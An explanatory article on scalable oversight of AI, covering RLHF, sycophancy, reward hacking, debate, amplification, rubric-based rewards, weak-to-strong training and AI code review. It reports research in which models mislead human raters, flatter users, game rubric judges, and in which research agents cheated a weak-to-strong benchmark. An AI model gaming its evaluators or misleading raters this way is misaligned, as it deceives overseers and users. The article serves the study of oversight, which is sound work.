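# Scalable oversight: AI evaluators for outputs people cannot check, and the place of human judgement

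## Why people cannot judge every AI output

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks where people cannot judge the output reliably or quickly enough without help. It matters because the common ways of training and checking AI systems depend at some point on a person judging which answers are good and which are bad. If the output is a contract of several thousand pages, or medical advice based on research the person does not know, their judgement may be little better than a guess. The usual response is to give part of the judging to other AI systems, called AI evaluators. The person who remains responsible for accepting or rejecting the output is called the overseer.

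### How ratings train a model

A large language model first learns to predict text, which does not by itself make it a good assistant. Developers can write ideal answers for it to copy, but people can rate the model's own answers more quickly and cheaply, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out. A comparison of two answers also carries information that a single ideal answer lacks. Training on such ratings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

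The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how developers trained InstructGPT, an early model built this way. They first fine-tuned a language model on instructions, then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can repeat the cycle with new human ratings, but the reward model does most of the scoring because human ratings cost too much.

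A common form of the reward model gives each answer a reward r and treats the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal rewards mean an even chance. In an idealised version of the last step, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to sum to one. A larger β shifts more probability towards answers with high rewards.

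Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model is equally likely to correct the user or to agree. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeable answer, its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. With β at 5, training makes the agreeable answer 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times as likely as the correction, so the trained model agrees with the false belief 88% of the time. Random rater errors mostly weaken the signal, but training can greatly amplify a bias that many raters share. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves more generally that training increases a behaviour when, among the original model's answers, that behaviour correlates positively with exponentially weighted reward. The effect is close to zero when the original model almost never agrees with the false belief.

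Reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) imagines an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for using more bleach and so pours it down the drain. The paper connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Human approval is also a measure that a system can exploit. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the well-known example of a simulated hand that learned to hover in front of a ball instead of grasping it.

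### The 2024 experiment on misleading answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this with real raters. They used two small models of about seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about long stories, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs for algorithmic problems. Thirty-five people hired online had three minutes to judge each story answer. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. Both tasks came with an answer key, so the researchers could check the raters' verdicts against it.

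They trained the story model in two ways, once with a reward model built for the task and once with a general one built from public preference data. For programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, a stand-in for what a hurried rater checks. Correctness barely improved in any setting, while the raters did worse:

| Setting | Change in rater approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
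|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the story model invented more convincing evidence, and some wrong programs passed every test that the raters thought to write.

The experiment has not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, went through the code and found that it cut the stories to a fraction of their length. In about 86–88% of examples the remaining text did not contain enough to determine the answer. The reward model received no story at all. Under those conditions training could hardly reward being right, and what remained was sounding right. Chandna and colleagues then reran the general-reward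 setting with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. (It also disappeared when they kept the newer model and put the cuts back, although accuracy then stayed near chance.)

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information by design, because real raters cannot read everything either. But their paper did not mention the cuts and presented the setup as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. The table therefore still describes how those raters performed with those models, but it is poor evidence of what a sound training process does by default.

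The critics themselves accept the general worry, and other evidence supports it better. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The model did well in behavioural tests, and trial users liked it. A few expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update and began to withdraw it within days. In a controlled comparison, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On the paper's marketplace benchmark, empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other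 kinds of misleading language became more frequent.

### What puts an output out of reach

The obvious reason is that some outputs are too difficult for people to judge. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of medical advice from a language model that has absorbed more research than any one clinician, along with a lot of debunked research. A layperson cannot tell whether an answer draws on the sound research or the debunked research, however long they look at it.

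Length can also prevent people from judging an output. A lawyer may be able to judge any single clause of a very long contract, but checking the whole contract takes so long that even one rating becomes too expensive. The same problem arises when each item is short but there are far too many of them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises this problem about the code and experiments of AI systems that do AI research, and its authors know of no literature on scaling human oversight itself to such quantities.

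More staff can help with the length and volume of outputs, but they help less with speed, because an action may take effect before anyone has read it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) adds that people often automate a task so that nobody has to watch it constantly.

Some questions also have no agreed answer. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, hold that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human values. A reader commented on their post that this fails on hard questions, because people answer differently in different contexts and sometimes reject their own answer on reflection. On such questions, even an expert with plenty of time has no settled answer to check an output against.

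### Two definitions and a second name

The meaning of "scalable oversight" has shifted along these lines. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues treated human attention as the scarce resource. In their example, a cleaning robot should please a user who spends a few hours inspecting the office, but nobody can spend hours on every training example. Training therefore has to combine quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, with a small number of careful inspections. A careful inspection gives the right verdict whenever someone does one.

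Bowman and colleagues drop that assumption. They define scalable oversight as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". An overseer of such a system might still approve a wrong answer after a week of checking, so oversight has to make verdicts more accurate as well as ration human attention.

Google DeepMind prefers the name "amplified oversight" for this second problem because "scalable" can also suggest spreading oversight over a large number of inputs (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets the standard that the overseer's feedback should be as good as if they understood all of the system's reasons for an output and could reflect on it without limit. BlueDot Impact notes that the field has no clear consensus on what "scalable oversight" covers.

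### Why checking can be easier than producing

Most of the hope for oversight comes from the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 could try the prime numbers in order and would fail 22 times before reaching 83, but checking the answer "83 × 97" takes one multiplication. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, has a similar distinction between problems that a computer can solve quickly (the class P) and problems whose solutions it can check quickly (NP). RLHF relies on the same gap, since raters don't need to be able to write the answers they judge.

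Checking an answer can take as much work as finding it when the claim is that something does not exist. To confirm that 8,053 has no such factors, a checker who knows only trial division must repeat the entire search. Similarly, a single flaw refutes "this program has no bugs" or "this contract has no loophole", but no short inspection can confirm either claim. An AI evaluator can help by looking for flaws. If it points to a few lines of the contract, a lawyer can quickly judge whether they are a problem. If it finds nothing, how strongly that suggests the contract is sound depends on the evaluator's record of finding flaws.

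Complexity theory also includes problems harder than NP, and some AI outputs may likewise be too hard for a person to evaluate at all. These outputs can include an AI evaluator's criticism.

### Counting an evaluator's errors

How far to trust an evaluator's silence depends on what sort of mistakes it makes. Suppose an evaluator inspects 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty, and flags those it considers faulty. The numbers are invented:

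| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 90 sound outputs that the evaluator flagged are false positives, and the 20 faulty ones that it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are faulty, here 80 out of 170, or 47%. Recall is the share of faulty outputs that the evaluator flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Low precision makes the overseer waste time on sound outputs, and low recall lets faulty ones through.

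Overall accuracy is 89%, slightly below the 90% that an evaluator would score by never flagging anything. Precision also depends on how common faults are. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs were faulty and the evaluator kept the same error rates, it would flag 8 of them along with 99 sound ones, and precision would fall to about 7%.

The meaning of "positive" varies between papers. Wen and colleagues count approval as the positive verdict, so their "false positive" is a wrong output that a rater accepted. In the table above, the same error is a false negative.

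### Testing a method when nobody can check the answer

All these measures need somebody who knows which outputs are faulty, but in the most important case nobody does. Bowman and colleagues get around this with sandwiching, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and the experts only score the result at the end. The participants stand in for humanity facing a system that knows more than any human, but in this case the experts can identify their mistakes.

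Their own trial was simplified and used existing answer keys instead of live experts. Participants chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model while answering 100 multiple-choice questions, either from specialised exams or about a long story under a five-minute limit.

| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
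| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model did better than people alone or the model alone, which was encouraging in 2022. But each row of human results rests on four people. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group, who had outscored the model without help, and participants learned the right answer after every question, which no real overseer of such a system would. Confidence was also a weak guide, since 19% of the exam answers on which the combined vote was most certain were wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other work on human–AI teams has found that the benefit depends heavily on the task. The design also needs tasks on which experts still outdo the model, and those become scarcer as models improve.

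*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues against scoring a judge on accuracy alone. The judge is the person or AI system that gives the final verdict. A judge who believed whatever the model said would score very well, because current models mostly tell the truth when left to choose, but would provide no oversight. For training, the important question is whether a model would gain by lying.

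Their measure, the agent score difference, compares two runs on the same question. In one, the model argues for the true answer, and the judge assigns that answer probability p(true). In the other, the model argues for the false answer, and the judge assigns that answer probability p(false). The score is log p(true) − log p(false). The two probabilities need not sum to one, since they come from separate runs. A judge who believes the honest model with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6 yields log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29, a modest advantage for honesty. The credulous judge assigns probability 1 in both runs, which yields a score of zero.

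In a small trial on 100 school mathematics problems, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a variant of the score equal to twice the gap between the two probabilities. Debate, in which two models argue opposite sides, scored between 1.37 and 1.42. A single argument with no opponent, their stand-in for RLHF, scored 1.23, no better than when the judge heard no argument. When the judge could question a single adviser, the score fell below 0.4, which suggests that the conversation gave a lying adviser more chances to persuade.

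The measure can be used with models at least as capable as the experts, but it needs questions with known answers and models that lie convincingly when told to. A model that lied without being told to might lie differently. The trial also reports averages, and a method can have a good average while failing on the rare output that does serious damage.

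## The families of scalable oversight methods

Methods of scalable oversight differ most in where an overseer gets help with outputs they cannot judge alone. Some methods split the task into parts that a person can judge. Others set AI systems against each other, add an AI critic, have an AI system apply written rules, or check the work step by step. Weak-to-strong training relies on knowledge a capable model has already learned, and mechanical checkers such as software tests evaluate the output by running a program.

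Published lists differ on which methods count as scalable oversight. *The Road to Artificial SuperIntelligence* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2024) includes sandwiching, although sandwiching is a way to test the other methods. The LessWrong wiki entry *Scalable Oversight* covers only approaches "in which AIs supervise each other", which would leave out a person who runs tests on a program. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) contrasts its own method with scalable oversight because the method is meant to produce good behaviour despite poor supervision, though both address the same problem.

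### Splitting the task

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person who gets a hard question asks a weak model several easier subquestions and combines its replies into an answer. If this answer is better than the model would give alone, it is a useful training example for the model. The improved model then gives better replies to subquestions, and the cycle repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the simplest version as training a model to imitate a person who has access to that same model.

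At first the model's replies are useless, so the person works alone and the model learns to copy the answers to easy questions. The model's answers then help the person with slightly harder questions. To save time, a second model learns how the person chooses subquestions and combines replies, and it produces the training examples from then on. If all goes well, the final model approximates the work of a very large team of copies of the person. If each question is split into ten subquestions, three levels of splitting already produce 1,000 small questions.

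Recursive reward modelling helps the person judge answers rather than produce them. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), the person first trains a model on a task simple enough to judge, by rating its outputs. That model then helps the person rate a second model on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. The paper's example is a model that writes a fantasy novel. The person rates the novel using reports from helper models that summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, each a much easier task than writing a novel.

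Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, put these ideas into practice at OpenAI. They trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to summarise books that averaged more than 100,000 words. In round numbers, the procedure works like this:

1. A program cuts a 100,000-word novel into 100 passages of 1,000 words.
2. People write 100-word summaries of some passages, and the model learns to imitate them. People then compare pairs of the model's own summaries, and their choices train a reward model, as in RLHF.
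3. The model's 100 summaries come to 10,000 words. The program joins them into ten groups of ten, and the model shortens each group to 100 words. People again write some examples and compare some pairs.
4. The ten new summaries come to 1,000 words, and from these the model writes a summary of the whole book. People can compare two such summaries without having read the novel.

A rater in this example never has to read much more than 1,000 words at a time. Wu and colleagues estimate that each data item would cost over 50 times as much if raters had to read the whole book.

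The procedure is a form of recursive reward modelling because the lower summaries help people judge the higher ones. It is also close to amplification, since a person with ten part-summaries can write a book summary that they could not have written unaided in the same time. Full amplification would also train a model to go straight from the book to the final summary. Wu and colleagues left this step out because it needed a model that could take in far more text at once than GPT-3 could.

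They tested the result on 40 popular books from 2020, and two people read each book in full. These readers scored more than 5% of the best model's summaries six out of seven, and more than 15% five out of seven. The average score was still well below that of human-written summaries, and many of the model's summaries read like lists of events. The last model, trained on every level of the tree, was noticeably worse than the one before it.

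Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries at any single level, because mistakes accumulated from one level to the next. Raters compared each summary only with the text directly below it. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance, and the model, given only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. A rater one level up would have taken the proposal as part of the story. Splitting a book also loses what develops gradually, such as resentment that builds through details each too minor for a chapter summary.

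Researchers do not yet know how many real tasks split well. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, using a hand-written program instead of a person to split them. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of splitting, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved puzzles. But Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not show whether people can split interesting real-world problems.

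Recursive reward modelling has a similar gap. If nobody thinks to check some aspect of the novel, training may push that aspect in any direction. The 2018 proposal also leaves open whether a helper's mistakes grow or shrink from one level to the next. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) called the method the basis of the company's main direction and warned that AI assistance could amplify even subtle biases in the assistant.

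The two methods also leave an overseer with different things to inspect. With the tree of summaries, a reader can often trace a suspicious claim back to its source passage. Amplification discards the subquestions after training, and the final model may reach its answers in a completely different way.

### Opponents and critics

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides, in the hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. A critic lists the faults it finds without arguing for a side. OpenAI reported that a model's critiques helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries, and that they also helped when other people had deliberately written the summaries to be plausible but wrong.

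Both approaches leave the verdict to a judge who may know less than the systems giving the arguments. Kim and colleagues point out that a model in training can learn to exploit the AI system that helps to supervise it, a weakness that extends to most of the families here.

### Checking steps and running tests

Process supervision judges each step, whereas outcome supervision judges only the final answer. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, which leaves 1/4. The answer is correct, so outcome supervision rewards it and makes the same mistake more likely. Process supervision marks the crossing-out as wrong. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes that a reward for the final answer carries no information about the quality of the reasoning, and describes newer schemes that penalise unsound steps in mathematics.

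Checking steps takes more work, since a ten-step solution needs ten judgements. It also requires steps that someone can judge separately. Even if every step shown is correct, a solution can still fail because it left one out.

Mechanical checkers need no judgement while they run. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, and a proof checker checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Training on such signals is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. People still have to choose the tests or state what needs proving, and their choices can miss errors. In the 2024 experiment on misleading answers, some incorrect programs passed every test their raters wrote.

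### Written principles and structured feedback

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of general principles instead of rating every answer. An AI system judges answers by these principles, and its judgements replace human preferences in training the reward model. Burns and colleagues note that the method begins with a round of RLHF, so it still uses some human ratings.

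A rubric is a list of criteria written for one question, so it can specify what a good answer to a particular medical question should contain, which a list of principles meant for every question cannot do. Rubrics are one form of structured feedback, which is a judgement given in separate parts instead of as one score or preference. In other forms, the parts can be steps of a solution, claims paired with their evidence, faults listed by a critic, or ratings of qualities such as accuracy and clarity.

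*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned rubrics into training rewards. An AI model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, guided by a reference answer. Each criterion was essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). In one version, an AI judge decided whether an answer met each criterion, and the reward was the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

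Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The criteria and answers here are invented:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist about another painkiller | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the two drugs interact | 0.3 | Met | Met |
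| Avoids telling the user to stop taking warfarin | 0.9 | Met | Not met |
| **Reward** | 2.9 in total | 2.2 / 2.9 = 0.76 | 2.0 / 2.9 = 0.69 |

HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, uses negative points for dangerous advice. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the score as the points earned divided by the highest possible positive total, with each criterion carrying between −10 and 10 points. If the first three criteria are worth 10, 7 and 3 points, and telling the user to stop warfarin is worth −9, answer A, which only leaves something out, scores 13/20, or 0.65, while answer B, which contains the dangerous advice, still scores 11/20, or 0.55. Rubric writers therefore have to decide whether an answer's strengths can make up for a serious fault at all.

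A preference between two answers carries at most one bit, and it does not show whether the rater cared about accuracy, length or tone. With a rubric, an overseer can see which criterion an answer failed, check that verdict, and change a criterion's weight if it turns out to be wrong.

Rubrics also improved training in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. Models trained with their best rubric method scored, in relative terms, up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions than models trained with a judge that gave each answer one overall score from 1 to 10. The lead was small when that judge could also see a reference answer, and the experiments did not compare rubrics with training on pairwise preferences.

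Their best version showed the judge the rubric and asked for a single overall score instead of adding up separate verdicts. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the judge what to look for, while separate verdicts mainly make the result easier for people to inspect and control.

Gunjal and colleagues also compared sources of rubrics, testing the trained models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training. Models trained with AI-written rubrics scored 35.9% if the AI system writing the rubrics had seen experts' reference answers and 32.0% if it had not. Models trained with human-written rubrics scored 34.8%.

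### How models game rubrics

Rubrics can also be reward hacked, either because the judge applies the criteria badly or because the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with a weak AI judge and once with a strong one. A reference panel of three of the best models available then graded the same answers.

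To measure the judge's mistakes, they looked at criteria that the model had newly satisfied according to the training judge, and counted how many of them all three panel members rejected. The shares take the criteria's weights into account:

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | Stayed within 15–21% | Stayed within 19–28% |

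With the weak judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was not progress by the panel's standard. The judges made ordinary errors, giving credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, merely implied the required statement, or covered the right topic without making the right claim. The mix of errors was almost the same for the strong and weak judges, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

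Even with the strong judge, training on medical questions produced answers that did better on the rubric but worse on overall quality. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

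The likely explanation is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that answers should advise the user to consult a healthcare provider, which a model can satisfy by adding the same disclaimer to everything. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational. They also ran each training setup only once, and their panel consists of AI models that may share the judges' blind spots. Still, the panel's two verdicts contradict each other, so at least one is a bad guide to quality.

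Researchers are trying several ways to detect or prevent reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge so that they can see when a model begins to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the model has no fixed target, and *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty criteria before training starts. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They took answers the model wrote when it could see the rubric and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without seeing it. With the weak judge, this likelihood stopped rising at about the point where quality, as judged by the panel, peaked, while the training reward kept climbing.

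### Learning from a weaker supervisor

All the methods so far are meant to improve the judgements that a model learns from. Research on weak-to-strong training studies how far a strong model can get when those judgements stay poor. The hope is that the strong model can already do the task and needs the judgements only to learn which task is wanted.

Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, let a small model stand in for the human supervisor. They trained it on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do, which they call the strong ceiling. Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is:

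PGR = (trained strong model − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

A performance gap recovered (PGR) score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as if all the labels had been correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a model with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with 70%. Its explanation is that the two models know different things, so the student can combine the supervisor's knowledge with its own. If the student would have reached 80% with correct labels, the PGR would be (75 − 70) / (80 − 70), or 0.5.

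On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2, which was released four years earlier. With unlimited data, a student would eventually copy the supervisor's errors too, so Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the strong model for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. EleutherAI, an open research group, tested a range of variants on publicly available models and found that only a version of this confidence term showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

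The strong model did much worse when trained as a reward model for a chatbot, usually recovering only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues therefore conclude that RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

The setup may also make the problem look easier than it is. The strong models' pretraining data already contained many examples of human-level work on these tasks, whereas nobody can supply examples of superhuman work. Future models may also be very good at predicting what people would say, including their errors, and could learn to do that instead of giving the best answer they can.

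In 2026, AI agents greatly improved on these methods, at least on small models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which a model with half a billion parameters supervised a student with four billion in predicting which chat answers people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the human result. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code.

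The 0.97 needs some caution because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a score based on the correct labels, according to *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. Someone supervising a superhuman model would have no such score to guide the search. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence, because only the settings of the agents' methods changed there.

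Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

When Anthropic tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account it had scored 0.78, so the highest-scoring method seems to remain untested at that scale.

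*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) suggests that a weak model's labels can compete with human ones on matters of taste. A half-billion-parameter model learned from 30% of a set of human preferences and labelled the rest for models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models scored 56.6% on average when trained on its labels, weighted by its confidence, and 53.9% when trained on the human labels. However, another AI model did the scoring, and the weak model still needed human preferences to learn from. As of 2026, weak-to-strong training works well in some small experiments, but developers do not have a version that works reliably on production models.

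### When the evaluator acts and what the person does

An evaluator can be used during training, in real time as a model responds, or in a later audit. With the same medical rubric, it could reward a model during training, block a bad answer before a patient sees it, or grade last month's conversations. The evaluator's errors have different consequences in each case. In training, a model makes many thousands of attempts and can learn to exploit a weakness in the evaluator, as in the rubric experiments. In real time, a false alarm delays sound work and a missed fault takes effect at once. A later audit allows slower, more careful checks, but any harm has already happened.

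The methods also give people different jobs. People can rate every item only when each is short or helpers have made it easy to judge. They can instead rate only the hard items and leave the rest to an AI evaluator, which works if the evaluator can tell which items are hard. In debate, people judge arguments, and with rubrics or tests, they write the rules and are responsible for noticing any gaps in them.

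Auditing a sample takes the least time but easily misses rare faults. If one output in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 100 will contain no dangerous output about 90% of the time.

The table shows the usual arrangement for each family, although developers often combine them:

| Family | Where the extra judging power comes from | When the evaluator usually acts | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
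| Iterated amplification | Splitting a question and having a model answer the parts | Training | Splits some questions and combines the answers |
| Recursive reward modelling | Helper models trained on easier tasks | Training | Rates outputs with the helpers' reports |
| Debate | An opponent with a reason to expose errors | Training or real time | Judges arguments |
| AI critics | A model that looks for faults | Training, real time or afterwards | Judges the listed faults and the output |
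| Constitutional AI | General principles that an AI system applies | Training | Writes the principles |
| Rubric rewards | Specific criteria that an AI system checks | Training, or afterwards in benchmarks | Writes criteria or reference answers, audits samples of verdicts |
| Process supervision | Separate judgement of each step | Training or real time | Rates steps, or only the hard ones |
| Weak-to-strong training | What the strong model already knows | Training | Rates examples as well as they can |
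| Mechanical checkers | Running tests or checking a formal proof | Training, real time or afterwards | Writes the tests or the statement to prove |

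## AI review of code at OpenAI

Code is convenient for testing AI critics because whether a program has a fault is usually a matter of fact, and people can often check by running it. OpenAI described a research critic called CriticGPT in June 2024. By December 2025, a more capable reviewer built into its coding agent, Codex, was checking every change to the company's own code.

### CriticGPT and the planted bugs

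In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) wanted to help the people who rated ChatGPT's code for training, who missed many of its mistakes. Training a model to critique code has the same problem, because raters have to judge critiques of code without knowing what is wrong with it.

The researchers solved this by having contractors insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractors then explained each bug as if they had caught it in a review. In one example, a function should return n separate empty lists. The altered version looks equivalent but repeats a single list n times, so a change to one appears in all of them. The researchers asked contractors to prefer bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts.

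The same contractor then rated several critiques of the altered program. Because they knew the bug, they could easily see which critiques had found it. The researchers used these ratings to train a model of the GPT-4 family with ordinary RLHF. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests, probably because raters disagreed more when they had no known bug to look for.

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with paid reviewers from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about fifty minutes on a program. CriticGPT still caught many more of the planted bugs, and raters preferred its critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself, they preferred its critiques 63% of the time. The paid reviewers wrote fewer comments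 and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely outperform CriticGPT. The comparison is also weak evidence about how engineers would do when reviewing code they maintain themselves.

CriticGPT also reported faults that did not exist, and it did so more often than people. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more invented ones. To control this balance, the researchers had the critic write many candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

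reward + λ × number of passages criticised

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which raises recall at the expense of precision.

In a further test, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and seldom added any. The resulting critiques were more complete than those of unaided people. They were no more complete than CriticGPT's own but had fewer invented faults. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred these critiques to those of unaided people 60% of the time, about as often as they preferred CriticGPT's alone.

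The critic had some success outside programming. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When people re-examined the answers it flagged, using its critiques, they found a serious problem in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% figure covers only answers the critic had already flagged.

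### Reading the whole repository

CriticGPT reviewed one short piece of code at a time. Professional developers work in a repository, which holds all of a project's files, and submit each change as a pull request for someone to review before it is added to the project. Most earlier AI reviewers read only the diff, the lines a change adds and removes.

Suppose a change makes a function expect a delay in milliseconds instead of seconds. The diff may look sensible while another file still passes the number 5, meaning five seconds. A reviewer that sees only the diff must guess or stay silent. With the whole repository, it can find every use of the function, and by running the code it can confirm that the program now waits five milliseconds.

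Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, found that GPT-5 caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the repository and could run code. Training it specifically for review improved the results further. OpenAI had experienced engineers judge comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz said that such engineers struggle to tell whether a comment is right when the code is not theirs. Even with familiar code, Trębacz sometimes thought a comment was wrong and discovered only after an hour's work that it was correct.

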